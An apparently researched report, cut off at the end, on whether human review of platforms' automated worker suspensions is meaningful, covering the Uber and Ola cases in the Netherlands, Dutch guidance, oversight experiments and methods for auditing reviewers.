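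Seattle may eventually provide better figures. Since July 2025, companies there have had to report every quarter how long challenges took, with separate figures for workers who got their accounts back and those who didn't. The city does not appear to have published these times yet. Its labour office reports that more than 30 workers regained access immediately when it opened an online complaints portal, which suggests reopening an account takes little time once someone looks at the case.

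Seattle's method will make some suspensions look shorter than they were. If a worker is still locked out at the end of a quarter, the company counts the days only up to that date. Someone who lost access on 20 March 2025 and returned in June would appear in the first quarter's figures as suspended for 10 days.

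## Uber's driver suspensions and the test of real human involvement

Even a reviewer with plenty of time may simply confirm the software's suggestion. Since 2020, drivers and Uber have argued about when such a confirmation counts as a human decision, mostly in the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters. The distinction matters because Article 22 of the GDPR restricts only decisions made by software alone.

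### Two employees in Kraków

Several British and Portuguese drivers went to court after Uber permanently closed their accounts for alleged fraud. They argued that software had made the decisions. Uber replied that the software only produced signals, which a specialist team then investigated, and that two employees had to agree before Uber deactivated a driver. On 11 March 2021, the Amsterdam District Court accepted this account and concluded that the deactivations were not solely automated.

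Uber's software could also automatically block an account for a short time when it detected possible fraud. The court considered such a block too temporary to have the serious effect that Article 22 requires.

On the same day, the court did find an automated decision in a case involving Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company. Ola's software deducted money from drivers' earnings for trips it classified as invalid, and no employee took part. A few weeks earlier, the court had also ordered Uber to reinstate six drivers, but Uber had not appeared in that case, so nobody had tested the evidence.

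The value of the rule about two employees depends on whether they judge separately. Suppose each reviewer notices 60% of wrong fraud flags. If they judge separately, both will miss 16% of the wrong flags (0.4 × 0.4). If the second reviewer copies the first, they will miss 40%, the same as one reviewer. Both arrangements produce unanimous decisions, so a court can learn very little from unanimity unless it also knows what each employee did.

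### What Uber could not show

The drivers appealed, and on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed with the lower court, holding that Uber had not shown the involvement of the team in Kraków, Poland, to be much more than symbolic. Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had. There was also no sign that anyone had spoken to the drivers before deciding.

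Uber claimed that people had made the decisions, and it held the evidence that could have supported this. Drivers in London or Lisbon could not find out what employees in Kraków had done. The court therefore did not have to establish that the employees had ignored the files. A platform that can describe its procedure but not what its staff did in a particular case risks losing, even if they did examine that case.

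The appeal court also treated several other processes as automated decisions with significant effects. At Uber, these included matching drivers with passengers and setting fares, which the district court had not considered significant enough. At Ola, they included a fraud probability score and an earnings profile that influenced the allocation of trips.

Uber had to tell the deactivated drivers which data and considerations led to their deactivation. It also had to explain the main factors in its matching and pricing systems and give drivers more of the personal data behind their profiles and ratings. Both companies had invoked trade secrets, but the court did not accept this as a reason to withhold the explanations altogether.

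The court's order included penalty payments if Uber did not comply. In October 2023, the district court found that Uber had still not properly explained the automated decisions to deactivated drivers, and €584,000 in penalties had become due. Separately, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €10 million that December for failing to inform drivers.

### The fine of almost €825 million

The same authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, announced a much larger fine of €824,990,000 on 21 August 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, the case began when 171 drivers turned to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, which complained to the French data protection authority, CNIL. The case moved to the Netherlands because Uber has its headquarters there.

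The authority found that Uber had committed two violations by making fully automated decisions with serious consequences and by not telling drivers enough about them. It found no human involvement in these decisions, whereas the Kraków case concerned the quality of a human review. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) distinguishes temporary suspensions for suspected fraud from temporary and permanent loss of access for low customer ratings. The table also includes the earlier court case because it concerned permanent deactivation for fraud.

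| Loss of access | Finding | Uber's position |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary, suspected fraud | Authority: no human involvement | Such suspensions were usually brief |
| Permanent, alleged fraud | Appeal court: Uber did not show that human review was much more than symbolic | Two employees decided unanimously |
| Temporary, low ratings | Authority: no human involvement | Its policies include human review and a way to dispute suspensions |
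| Permanent, persistently low ratings | Authority: no human involvement | It never automated permanent deactivation |

Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026) gives two examples of behaviour that Uber's systems identified as suspected fraud: taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them. A driver can have a good reason for a detour, such as a closed road, and a person reviewing the case before the suspension could have asked the driver about it.

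Uber replied that these suspensions were brief, an argument that resembles the district court's reasoning in 2021. The authority took a stricter view because drivers without access to their accounts could not earn anything through Uber. The argument would fail under the Platform Work Directive, which requires a person to decide on suspensions and makes no exception for short ones.

The two sides disagree about what happened with low ratings. Uber told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivation. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* also reports that Uber told another news outlet it "no longer" permanently deactivates accounts through automated systems alone. "No longer" suggests that it once did, although the wording may just be careless. A log of individual deactivations from those years would be much better evidence than either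 statement.

Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It says that 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts in 2021 because of low ratings. This number covers only one year and one of the reasons for losing access. It leaves out drivers whom the software temporarily suspended for suspected fraud, probably a larger group. It also doesn't show how many of the 126 cases a person examined. The authority has not published a total, so the scale of the practice remains unclear.

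The authority based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover of about €44.5 billion in 2025. The fine is about 1.85% of that turnover, less than half of the 4% maximum. Ravia and Hammer (2026), in *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation*, note that Uber has since stopped the practices.

Most accounts date the conduct to 2018–2022, but The Next Web gives 2020–2022. The decision, dated 17 August, would settle such details, but The Next Web reports that neither Uber nor the authority had published the full text when the fine became known. The public summaries don't explain how the authority established that nobody had reviewed the deactivations for low ratings.

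Reports also differ on whether Uber has already appealed. Reuters and ABC Color's *Países Bajos multa a Uber con 825 millones por violar los derechos* (2026) wrote that it would, while PPC Land wrote that it already had. Uber is still contesting the fines of 2023 and 2024 as well, so a final answer could take years. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) expects the appeal to help clarify where a recommendation becomes a decision. It may not, because if the judges only have to determine whether any employee took part, they won't need to say how carefully an employee has to review a recommendation.

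### The Dutch guidance on human intervention

The authority had already tried to answer that question in general terms in a draft it opened for consultation in March 2025, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025). The draft covers the people who review decisions, the design of the technology, the surrounding process and the organisation's responsibility for all three. It repeats a warning from the European guidelines on Article 22 that companies cannot escape the rule "by fabricating human involvement".

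According to the draft, reviewers should consider all relevant information, including facts the software did not use. In one example, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, but a reviewer sees that the worker had a dentist appointment. In another, a delivery company's software selects complaints by the customer's rating, and a person checks whether the complaint is specific and serious enough to act on, which the reviewer could not judge from the rating alone.

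Reviewers also need enough time. The draft sets no minimum because the right amount depends on the decision, but it warns against daily targets. Reviewers must also be able to overrule the software in practice. The draft describes a manager who may have full authority on paper and immediately sees that an alert concerns the wrong employee, but has never learned how to correct the system.

Fear of punishment can keep staff from overriding an algorithm, just as the lack of an override button can. The draft cites Polish employment offices, where a handbook told staff that the system recorded every correction. Staff rarely overrode the algorithm because they feared punishment for mistakes. Any log that records overrides could discourage them in the same way if managers expect staff to justify each one.

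The authority summarised the responses in May 2025 and published the final guidance on 23 July. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) reports that the final guidance keeps the four parts. It calls for reviewers to have manageable workloads and real authority to override decisions, and for monitoring of how often they do so.

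The guidance has less legal force than that list may suggest. Respondents to the consultation had asked whether it would be binding, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making*. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' notice *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) presents it as practical help for organisations. A platform that departs from the guidance does not automatically break the law, but ignoring it would be unwise because the same authority investigates complaints.

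The notice also says that the guidance does not settle what counts as a decision or when a decision affects someone significantly. A platform therefore can't use the guidance to determine whether a two-hour suspension falls under Article 22.

Earlier advice to the Dutch government is more helpful on when a person must be involved. According to a parliamentary document from the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house, the authority considered automated risk selection by the tax, benefits and customs services. Under certain conditions, software may select people without a specific legal basis if officials use the selection only to decide whether to ask questions or gather information. A person must meaningfully handle the case before any consequences follow.

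On a labour platform, this would let software flag a driver for a suspicious detour and let a reviewer ask about it, but the software could not suspend the driver while the review is pending.

### What a log would have to prove

The time of each step is the easiest thing to check. If the software suspends an account at 08:00 and a reviewer opens the file at 09:10, the log shows that no person made the initial decision. However good the review is, the driver has already lost access for 70 minutes. A log that stores only the final status and the reviewer's name would not show that the suspension came before the review.

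If the reviewer did act first, the log has to show what the review involved. This table continues the invented example of the late courier and compares two records. The short record comes from a reviewer who confirms the suspension, and the full record comes from one who investigates. The full record also includes a new message from the courier.

| Question | Short record | Full record |
|---|---|---|
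| Who decided? | "Operations team" | A named reviewer with training in performance cases and the power to reject flags |
| What did the reviewer see? | Score of 3.95 | Score, one-star rating, arrival at 19:15 and delivery at 19:45 |
| How long did it take? | Not recorded | Opened Saturday 09:10; 10 minutes of reading; decided Sunday 09:20 |
| Was the courier heard? | Not recorded | Courier wrote on Saturday that the food was not ready |
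| What spoke against the flag? | Not recorded | 18 unexplained minutes; restaurant confirmed handover at 19:33 |
| What was the result, and why? | "Suspend: low score" | Flag rejected and rating removed, because the kitchen caused the delay |

The short record shows that someone clicked a button. A careful reviewer could have left the same entry, so it does not prove that the reviewer was careless. But a platform that has to prove human involvement cannot rely on work it did not record.

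Contrary evidence is particularly useful because the software's output can't supply it. If the courier says that the kitchen was slow and the reviewer still suspends the account, the log should contain the courier's message and the reason for rejecting it. A generic sentence such as "all circumstances considered" would fit any case, and if hundreds of files contain it, an inspector has good reason to suspect that staff pasted it in.

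Where two employees must agree, each should record a conclusion before seeing the other's. Otherwise, someone reading the log can't tell whether the second employee reviewed the case or copied the first one's conclusion.

### Checking the time

The time between opening and closing a file is only a rough measure. A reviewer may leave the file open during lunch, or decide an obvious case correctly in a minute. Very short times are more informative, because nobody can read ten pages of trip records in eight seconds.

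Even without these times, an inspector can calculate an upper limit from staffing figures. Suppose five reviewers each work 37.5 hours a week and together decide 4,500 cases:

5 × 37.5 × 60 ÷ 4,500 = 2.5 minutes per case

If two reviewers must examine every case separately, each has only 75 seconds. Meetings and breaks reduce this further. An inspector could compare this figure with the time it takes to read a few typical files. If reading the evidence takes six minutes, most of the cases can't have received two full reviews, whatever the written procedure requires.

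### How often reviewers disagree

A team that confirms every recommendation might not be reviewing them properly, or the software might be right almost every time. Rechecking a random sample can help to show which is true, as it can with wrongful suspensions.

A high rejection rate can also mislead. In this invented test, each reviewer gets 100 flags, of which 20 are wrong:

| Reviewer | Wrong flags rejected | Correct flags rejected | All flags rejected |
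|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 0% |
| Rejects every fifth flag without reading it | About 4 of 20 | About 16 of 80 | 20% |
| Examines each case | 18 of 20 | 2 of 80 | 20% |

The last two reviewers have the same rejection rate, although only one of them reads the files. The Dutch draft treats this rate as a starting point for investigation, which seems right. It also suggests planting misleading data or wrong outputs to check whether reviewers notice. A platform could do this with copies of old cases, so that no worker loses access during the test.

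A handful of planted cases is weak evidence of how well a reviewer catches errors. A reviewer who notices only half of all errors still has a 19% chance of finding at least four out of five, but only about a 0.6% chance of finding at least 16 out of 20. The planted cases must also resemble ordinary work, because reviewers who recognise a test will probably read it more carefully than the rest of the queue.

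Good test results would not prove that a person properly considered a particular driver's case. The driver needs the record of that case to establish this. An authority investigating a whole platform needs both the test results and the case records, because a few well-documented cases could be exceptions.

Public bodies also have trouble proving meaningful human involvement. In its response to the authority, the Dutch tax administration (Belastingdienst) lists the authority's concern that meaningful human intervention did not always follow an automated selection, or that the administration had not yet been able to demonstrate that it did, two possibilities that an outsider cannot tell apart.

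## Whether reviewers correct wrong decisions

A case record can show that a reviewer read the file, spent ten minutes on it and gave a reason, but the reviewer may still have been wrong. In experiments, some people who checked decisions made by software left serious mistakes uncorrected, and others replaced good decisions with worse ones.

### What a useful override requires

The reviewer in the late courier's case rejected the flag after the restaurant confirmed that it had handed over the food at 19:33, a time the software did not have. A reviewer who sees only the score and the star rating might still notice an unfair rule, but is much less likely to improve on the software's result.

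The reviewer also has to recognise the error, which in this case meant noticing 18 unexplained minutes. The last two conditions, which also appear in the Dutch draft guidance, are that the reviewer has the power to change the result and is not punished for using it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people can intervene only if they have both understanding and control. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that where managers measure throughput, overriding a decision should not harm the reviewer's career.

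A team can do fairly well on all four conditions and still miss most errors. Suppose each condition holds for 80% of the software's wrong decisions, independently of the others:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

The team would correct 41% of the wrong decisions. If training enabled its reviewers to recognise every error, the team would still correct only 51%, because the other three conditions would fail as often as before.

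Reviewers can rely on software too much or too little. Over-reliance, known as automation bias and addressed in Article 14 of the AI Act, can lead a reviewer to approve a recommended suspension of an honest worker. Algorithm aversion is a distrust of software that makes people reject good suggestions, so a reviewer may let a fraudster keep working even when the software correctly recommends suspension.

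### Experiments with a person in the loop

*Algorithmic Management with Human Oversight* (Schauer, Schikowski and Schnurr, 2025), the experiment closest to platform work, compares human management, algorithmic management, and algorithmic management with human oversight. Its preliminary findings indicate that oversight can improve decisions and increase workers' trust in the system. The abstract gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the improvement, so this is weak evidence for now.

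Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, found the opposite for accuracy. Their 292 participants, most of them students at ETH Zurich, predicted how well American high school students had done in a maths test. They could take advice from a statistical model or from another person, and were told that both were wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. Of the participants, 108 had to submit the advice unchanged and 184 could adjust it.

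Participants who could not adjust the model's advice chose the model 66% of the time, and those who could adjust it chose it seven percentage points more often. But their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They changed advice with large errors less often, and by smaller amounts, than advice with small errors. They were also more confident in their predictions, at 48 out of 100 compared with 41 for the other group.

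The participants saw only the student profiles that the model used, and nobody told them during the experiment whether their predictions were right, so they could not learn from their mistakes. Their situation resembles that of a reviewer who sees only the software's inputs. The results apply less to a reviewer who can gather other facts, for example by phoning a restaurant.

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) tested the value of managers' overrides at Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, by secretly blocking some of them. Zalando's software sets discounts, and managers who follow one part of the fashion market, such as men's outdoor clothing, can override them. The managers had information that the software lacked. For example, they might hear of a new trend before it appeared in the sales data. But they chose one discount for all countries,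 while the software could choose a different one for each.

The first experiment covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries and lasted 15 days. To limit the company's risk, the researchers included only the overrides that a company forecast ranked in the bottom half. Blocking them raised profit by 237%, although sales fell by 65%. The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked all overrides for 13 days. Among products that managers had tried to discount, revenue fell by 38% and profit did not change significantly. But blocking the better-ranked half of the overrides reduced profit, so the average effect combined losses from blocking useful overrides with gains from blocking harmful ones.

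Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando, but the results are fairly convincing because assignment was random and the managers did not know about the test. The results also show that a second approval can add little. Another manager had to approve the discounts, but did so in batches of up to thousands of products and checked only the overall level. A second approval of a suspension would add just as little if the employee giving it approved a whole page of names at once.

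A platform would do better to use a forecast like Zalando's to send doubtful overrides to another person than to block them. Blocking would be riskier for suspensions than for dress prices because Zalando can see within weeks whether a price made money, while a platform may never learn whether a suspended courier was honest. A forecast based on past reviews would also repeat the reviewers' mistakes, and blocking overrides would undermine the authority to override that the Platform Work Directive requires.

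### When the software discriminates

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment on whether people stop software from discriminating. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran it in 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to in each pair. One group decided alone. Another received advice from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality, and a third from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans.

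The researchers told participants that relying on the generic model could lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how much each characteristic, including gender, raised or lowered an applicant's grade. Participants still followed the generic model as often as the fair one.

Participants did not follow either model very closely. Even when one applicant had a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, which the researchers describe as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. But people can reject many of a model's recommendations and still adopt its biases. Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans, while those who used the generic model discriminated against women and Italians. The fair model removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

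In interviews afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. Platform reviewers may feel the same pressure if their manager talks mostly about late deliveries. The setting was artificial, since participants hired people to add up numbers or lent them small sums, but the participants were experienced professionals. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's policy research unit, concludes from the study that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination.

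These experiments don't show that people generally trust software too much or too little. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026) reviewed economic experiments from 2020 to 2026 and also found that they don't fit simple accounts of algorithm aversion.

### Riders, pay and trust

Workers may value having a human manager even if that manager corrects no wrong decisions. Li and Bitterly (2024), in *How Perceived Lack of Benevolence Harms Trust of Artificial Intelligence Management*, surveyed 400 delivery riders in mainland China. The half managed by software alone trusted management less than the half who also had human managers, with average ratings of 3.62 and 4.33. They also thought management cared less about them.

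The two groups differed in other ways, such as training and the freedom to choose their hours. Adjusting for these differences reduced the gap in trust from 0.71 to 0.49 points, and differences the survey did not measure might explain some of the rest. The researchers therefore added three experiments in which they kept the managers' actions and messages the same. *AI managers may be efficient* (2025), an article from the researchers' university, HKUST, reports that people thought an identical email or decision less benevolent when they believed it came from AI.

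A platform could gain workers' trust by putting an employee's name on an automated suspension, but the name would not help a wrongly suspended courier. Workers' trust is therefore a poor measure of whether reviewers correct mistakes.

Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, measured what managers decided. They hired 382 Minecraft players to make an iron pickaxe in three ten-minute rounds. After each round, a manager rated the worker as a beginner, intermediate or advanced, and the worker received nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents accordingly.

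| Manager | Workers rated "advanced" | Average pay per round |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 46% | 29 cents |
| Person advised by rule-based software | 31% | 26 cents |
| Rule-based software alone | 1% | 18 cents |
| Software trained on people's ratings of game videos | 1% | 11 cents |

The advised managers gave fewer top ratings than those who decided alone, but far more than the software did. Pay did not differ significantly between the two groups of managers. Nobody knows which ratings were right, so the advised managers may have corrected ratings from the software that were too harsh, or they may simply have been generous.

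Workers under the rule-based software earned about 40% less than those under a person, yet they considered their treatment just as fair. A rating below their own estimate of their skill bothered them less when it came from this software. If platform workers react the same way, they may not complain about some wrong scores, and reviewers who wait for complaints will miss those scores. The study lasted only about 40 minutes and most participants were young men, so workers who depend on the money for months might react differently.

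### Explanations, screens and time pressure

An explanation can help a reviewer only if the reviewer reads it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that the researchers had assumed participants would read all the explanations in detail, but realised from the data that this was wrong. Reading an explanation may not be enough. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, cites an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after being told how the algorithm worked.

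Wrong advice can also lead people to make worse decisions than they would have made alone. In two experiments, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had participants judge defendants with help from a supposed AI system, and incorrect help affected their judgments (*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 2020 study in which even dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from AI.

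The design of a screen can change which mistakes people make without changing how many they make. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares screens that recommend an answer with screens that help users examine the possibilities themselves. Users performed equally well with both, but their decision thresholds differed. Thresholds changed over time only for users who saw recommendations, and experts were as susceptible to this as novices.

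The paper uses signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two kinds of case apart from the threshold at which they act. Two invented reviewers each examine 100 wrong flags and 100 correct ones:

| | Cautious reviewer | Eager reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags rejected | 69 | 93 |
| Correct flags rejected | 7 | 31 |
| Right decisions out of 200 | 162 | 162 |

The theory measures their ability as

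d′ = z(H) − z(F)

and their threshold as

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of wrong flags that a reviewer rejects, and F is the share of correct flags that they reject. The function z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Both reviewers have a d′ of about 2.0, but c is about 0.5 for the cautious reviewer and about −0.5 for the eager one, so the cautious reviewer needs much more evidence before rejecting a flag.

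The two reviewers are equally accurate, but the cautious one leaves 31 honest workers suspended, compared with 7 for the eager one. A platform that changes its review screen should therefore check both kinds of mistake, even if overall accuracy has not changed.

Short experiments may miss changes that take weeks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but later gradually returned to their earlier habits. Faas, Langer and Baum (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors for three months as they oversaw an AI learning assistant. Eight people are too few for general figures, but the researchers could follow how the work changed. They also distinguish the parts of the work that better screens can support from the parts that better screens cannot.

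Time pressure is harder to judge because no recent experiment seems to have varied how many minutes a platform's reviewers get for each case. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says automation bias is worst where people handle many cases. This is plausible, but a manager cannot use it to determine whether six minutes are enough. A platform could find out by giving reviewers similar test cases on a quiet morning and a busy Friday evening.

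### Two teams that override 5% of cases

An override rate measures the share of decisions that reviewers change, but not whether those changes are correct. In a hypothetical example, software recommends 1,000 suspensions, of which 60 are wrong. Two teams each override 50 of the recommendations, or 5%.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suspensions prevented | 45 | 5 |
| Justified suspensions prevented | 5 | 45 |
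| Wrong suspensions left in place | 15 | 55 |
| **Mistakes after review** | **20** | **100** |

Without any review there would have been 60 mistakes. Team A reduces them to 20, and team B increases them to 100.

Team B's reviewers do slightly better than chance. If they had picked 50 cases to override at random, they would on average have prevented three wrong suspensions and 47 justified ones. Careless overrides are mostly wrong when the software is usually right, so ordering a team to override more often could easily make its decisions worse.

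One kind of mistake may be more serious than the other. Team B prevents nine justified suspensions for every wrongful one, so its work would be better than no review only if a wrongful suspension did more than nine times as much harm as leaving a fraudster's account open. At ten times, it would be slightly better. Team A would still do far more good under any of these assumptions.

To tell the teams apart, the platform has to recheck both the 50 overrides and a random sample of the other 950 cases. A sample of 200 would contain, on average, about three mistakes by team A or about twelve by team B.

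### Planted errors and blind second review

The Dutch draft guidance suggests planting errors, which makes this checking easier. The test should also include correct recommendations, or a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score. The test can also show why a reviewer fails. If the file contains a clear contradiction and the reviewer misses it, they failed to recognise the error. If the reviewer needs to ask the restaurant for the handover time and doesn't, they may have lacked the time or the phone number. If the reviewer rejects the flag in the test system but cannot restore the score, the platform has not given them the power to correct the decision.

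*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends using cases known to have been decided wrongly to train reviewers too. The platform should test reviewers on different cases, since a person may remember a particular case without learning to recognise similar errors.

Planted errors cover only mistakes that somebody has thought of. A blind second review, in which the reviewer sees the evidence but not the first reviewer's conclusion or the software's recommendation, can find others. If the software flagged every file in the queue, the reviewer already knows what it recommended, so the platform has to mix in unflagged files.

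High agreement between the two reviewers can be misleading. If each approves 95% of recommendations at random, they will still agree in about 90.5% of cases:

0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905

Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, subtracts this chance level. If the two reviewers agree in 92% of cases, kappa is

(0.92 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.16

On this scale, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A 92% agreement rate would look impressive on a dashboard, but these reviewers agree barely more often than they would by chance.

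The overlap between two separate reviews can also give a rough idea of how many errors both missed. Suppose the first reviewer finds 30 wrong suspensions and the second finds 24, with 18 cases on both lists, and further checks confirm them all. The second reviewer found 18 of the first reviewer's 30, or 60%. If the second reviewer also found 60% of all the wrong suspensions, there are about 40 in total:

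30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40

Together the reviewers found 36 errors, so they probably both missed about four more. The true number missed is likely to be higher, because some errors are hard for anyone to spot. If the log lacked the handover time, both reviewers would blame the courier, and their agreement would not show that the courier was at fault. A few cases should therefore go to someone who collects new evidence from the courier and the restaurant.

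### Does a right to a human decision protect workers?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can give false assurance. Such rules assume that people can catch the software's mistakes, but the evidence often contradicts this. If they can't, the rule makes flawed software seem acceptable, and the person who approved its result may get the blame. Green and Yiling Chen had earlier tested how people assessed defendants with and without a risk score. Gaube and colleagues cite that experiment as evidence that oversight can add errors and biases.

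Gaube and her co-authors share much of the concern. They warn of an "illusion of human control" when an organisation makes people responsible for harm they cannot prevent. They propose designing oversight so that different people have clear tasks. One person might correct single decisions while another looks for patterns over weeks. On a labour platform, the second person could discover that couriers' scores fall when restaurants are slow and get the rule changed, which no reviewer of individual suspensions could do alone.

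In his policy brief on the AI Act, Walter (2023) argues that people should monitor AI only where they are proven able to prevent harm in the particular case. The Parliament Magazine's article similarly calls for mandatory tests of human oversight, but it also notes that people have succeeded, as when child welfare experts in the UK corrected wrong algorithmic advice. Such tests seem the most useful answer to Green, because they can distinguish review teams that work from those that exist only for show.

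A labour platform would need to apply Walter's standard carefully. If tests showed that reviewers often failed, the platform might decide to remove them and let the software suspend people without review. Such results would be at least as good a reason to stop the suspensions until the review works.

In *Should we ban automated decisions?* (2025), Jeremias Adams-Prassl, a law professor at Oxford, questions whether there should be a general right to a human decision, as in Article 22 of the GDPR. He finds that courts and authorities disagree on when a decision is "solely" automated, and that one rule can't suit consumer credit, healthcare and employment equally well. He also argues that the technical research does not support a general ban on automated decisions, because human intervention can be counterproductive.

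In the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice decided that a credit agency's automated score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to decide on a contract. This could help a worker whose reviewer routinely follows a score. But the court did not say how much reliance counts as drawing strongly. The case also concerned two separate companies, while a labour platform usually both calculates the score and employs the reviewer. Adams-Prassl thinks the judgment has added to the confusion.

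Adams-Prassl would replace the general rule with bans on particular automated decisions and with human involvement at other points. Workers could help shape the system before it makes decisions and challenge individual results afterwards, with regular reviews of the whole system. His doubts do not extend to dismissal, since in a later policy brief, *Regulating AI at Work*, he still wants to prohibit automated termination and require meaningful human involvement. Article 10(5) of the Platform Work Directive already resembles this ban, although it also covers suspensions and restrictions.

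One reply to his more general doubts is that accuracy isn't the only reason to involve a person. His own brief warns that decisions without human involvement can alienate workers and violate their dignity, particularly in disciplinary cases. Another reply is that a clear ban on fully automated decisions is easier to enforce, even if it guarantees only that a person was present. An authority can establish fairly easily that nobody took part in a suspension, as the Dutch authority said it did with Uber, but it may need months to show that thousands of decisions were inaccurate.

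The later brief also proposes a right to accurate decisions, supported by rights to explanation, review and correction much like those in Article 11 of the Directive. This would help the late courier more than a human decision alone, because an employee could look at the score of 3.95 and confirm the suspension. Under a right to accuracy, the platform would also have to correct the record of who caused the delay.

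## What workers and customers see, and how workers challenge a decision

Nobody saw the late courier's whole delivery. The customer watched a map, the courier stood in a restaurant, and the platform received data from both phones. The table continues this invented example and assumes that couriers see their ratings only as totals, as they do at Glovo.

| Time | Customer | Courier | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
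| Friday 19:15 | Sees the courier's dot reach the restaurant | Learns that the food isn't ready | Records the arrival |
| 19:15–19:33 | Sees the dot stay still while the promised time of 19:27 passes | Waits at the counter | Receives the location but no handover time |
| 19:45 | Gets dinner 18 minutes late | Has ridden for the usual 12 minutes | Records a late delivery |
| 19:50 | Gives one star | Sees the average fall, but not which order caused it | Links the rating to the order and lowers the score |
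| Saturday 08:00 | Sees nothing | Sees nothing | Flags the account for possible suspension |

The customer's rating of a late dinner delivery flagged the courier for possible suspension. The courier knows why the delivery was late but can't see that a suspension may be coming. The platform recorded the flag without the cause of the delay, and the customer doesn't know about the flag or the cause.

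### Why a live map can mislead customers

For *When Data Becomes Judgment*, Yibo Meng and three colleagues interviewed 23 customers and 17 couriers of Chinese food delivery platforms. Customers followed the courier's position, route and estimated arrival time, as well as the order's status, and many treated anything unusual as a sign of bad behaviour. One customer who saw "just one dot sitting there without moving" thought couriers were stalling or busy with another order. Another planned rest times around the estimated arrival and wanted penalties for couriers who missed it. A third watched a courier turn round shortly before arriving and concluded he was "playing tricks".

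These suspicions can be right. One courier acknowledged that some colleagues take on too many orders at once, which leads to winding routes. But a closed road has the same effect, and one customer in the study wrongly criticised a courier who was only passing through an area with poor reception.

A stationary dot on the customer's map is weak evidence of what caused a delay. In an invented example, kitchens cause 90 out of 100 long stops at restaurants and slow couriers cause the other 10. The dot looks the same in all 100 cases, so a customer who always blames the courier is wrong 90 times. Updating the map every second instead of every minute would still not show the cause.

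The map can even make the judgment worse. A customer who knew only that dinner was late might suspect the kitchen, the traffic or the platform. The map lets the customer watch the courier for half an hour but doesn't show the kitchen. People tend to explain what others do by their character and overlook their circumstances, which psychologists call correspondence bias. Meng and his colleagues think that detailed tracking encourages this bias when it doesn't show the causes of a delay.

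Couriers know that customers are watching them on a map. One avoided faster shortcuts through areas without a signal because the customer would lose sight of the courier there. Another sometimes delivered a more distant order first because its status looked more likely to alarm the customer. A third would move a little during a long wait, or message the customer in advance.

These habits also make the data less useful to a reviewer. If the late courier had ridden around the block to look busy, the location record would not show 18 minutes at the restaurant.

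The study can't establish how common any of this is. The researchers recruited volunteers through social media and asked them to remember past deliveries, and couriers may have left out conduct that made them look bad. No customer and courier described the same delivery. Some customers distrusted the platform's data, and some couriers ignored how their movements appeared on the map. All the interviews took place in China, where complaints can lead to fines for couriers. The study had no comparison group of customers without a map, so it explains how tracking could produce unfair ratings but doesn't measure whether it produces more of them.

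### Showing the cause of a delay

Workers and customers both wanted the platform to explain delays. One customer didn't mind food being a little late but wanted to know why. A courier wanted the app to record when he reached the restaurant and when he left, so he wouldn't have to keep explaining delays himself. The late courier's log is missing the time of departure from the restaurant.

The researchers suggest replacing a single arrival time with a range, such as 15 to 22 minutes, and splitting the customer's progress bar into preparation and travel. The split bar would have shown Friday's customer that the food was still in the kitchen. They also propose a button that lets couriers report problems such as a closed road. The app would mark the report as verified if data from another courier nearby supported it.

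Nobody has tested these ideas with customers. The researchers point out that couriers could agree to confirm each other's false reports, and that a courier working alone might get no confirmation of a real delay. Customers might then trust an unverified report even less than no report. The split progress bar seems safer to try first because it needs no second courier. A platform could show it to a random half of customers and compare the two groups' ratings after kitchen delays.

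### What a usable notice contains
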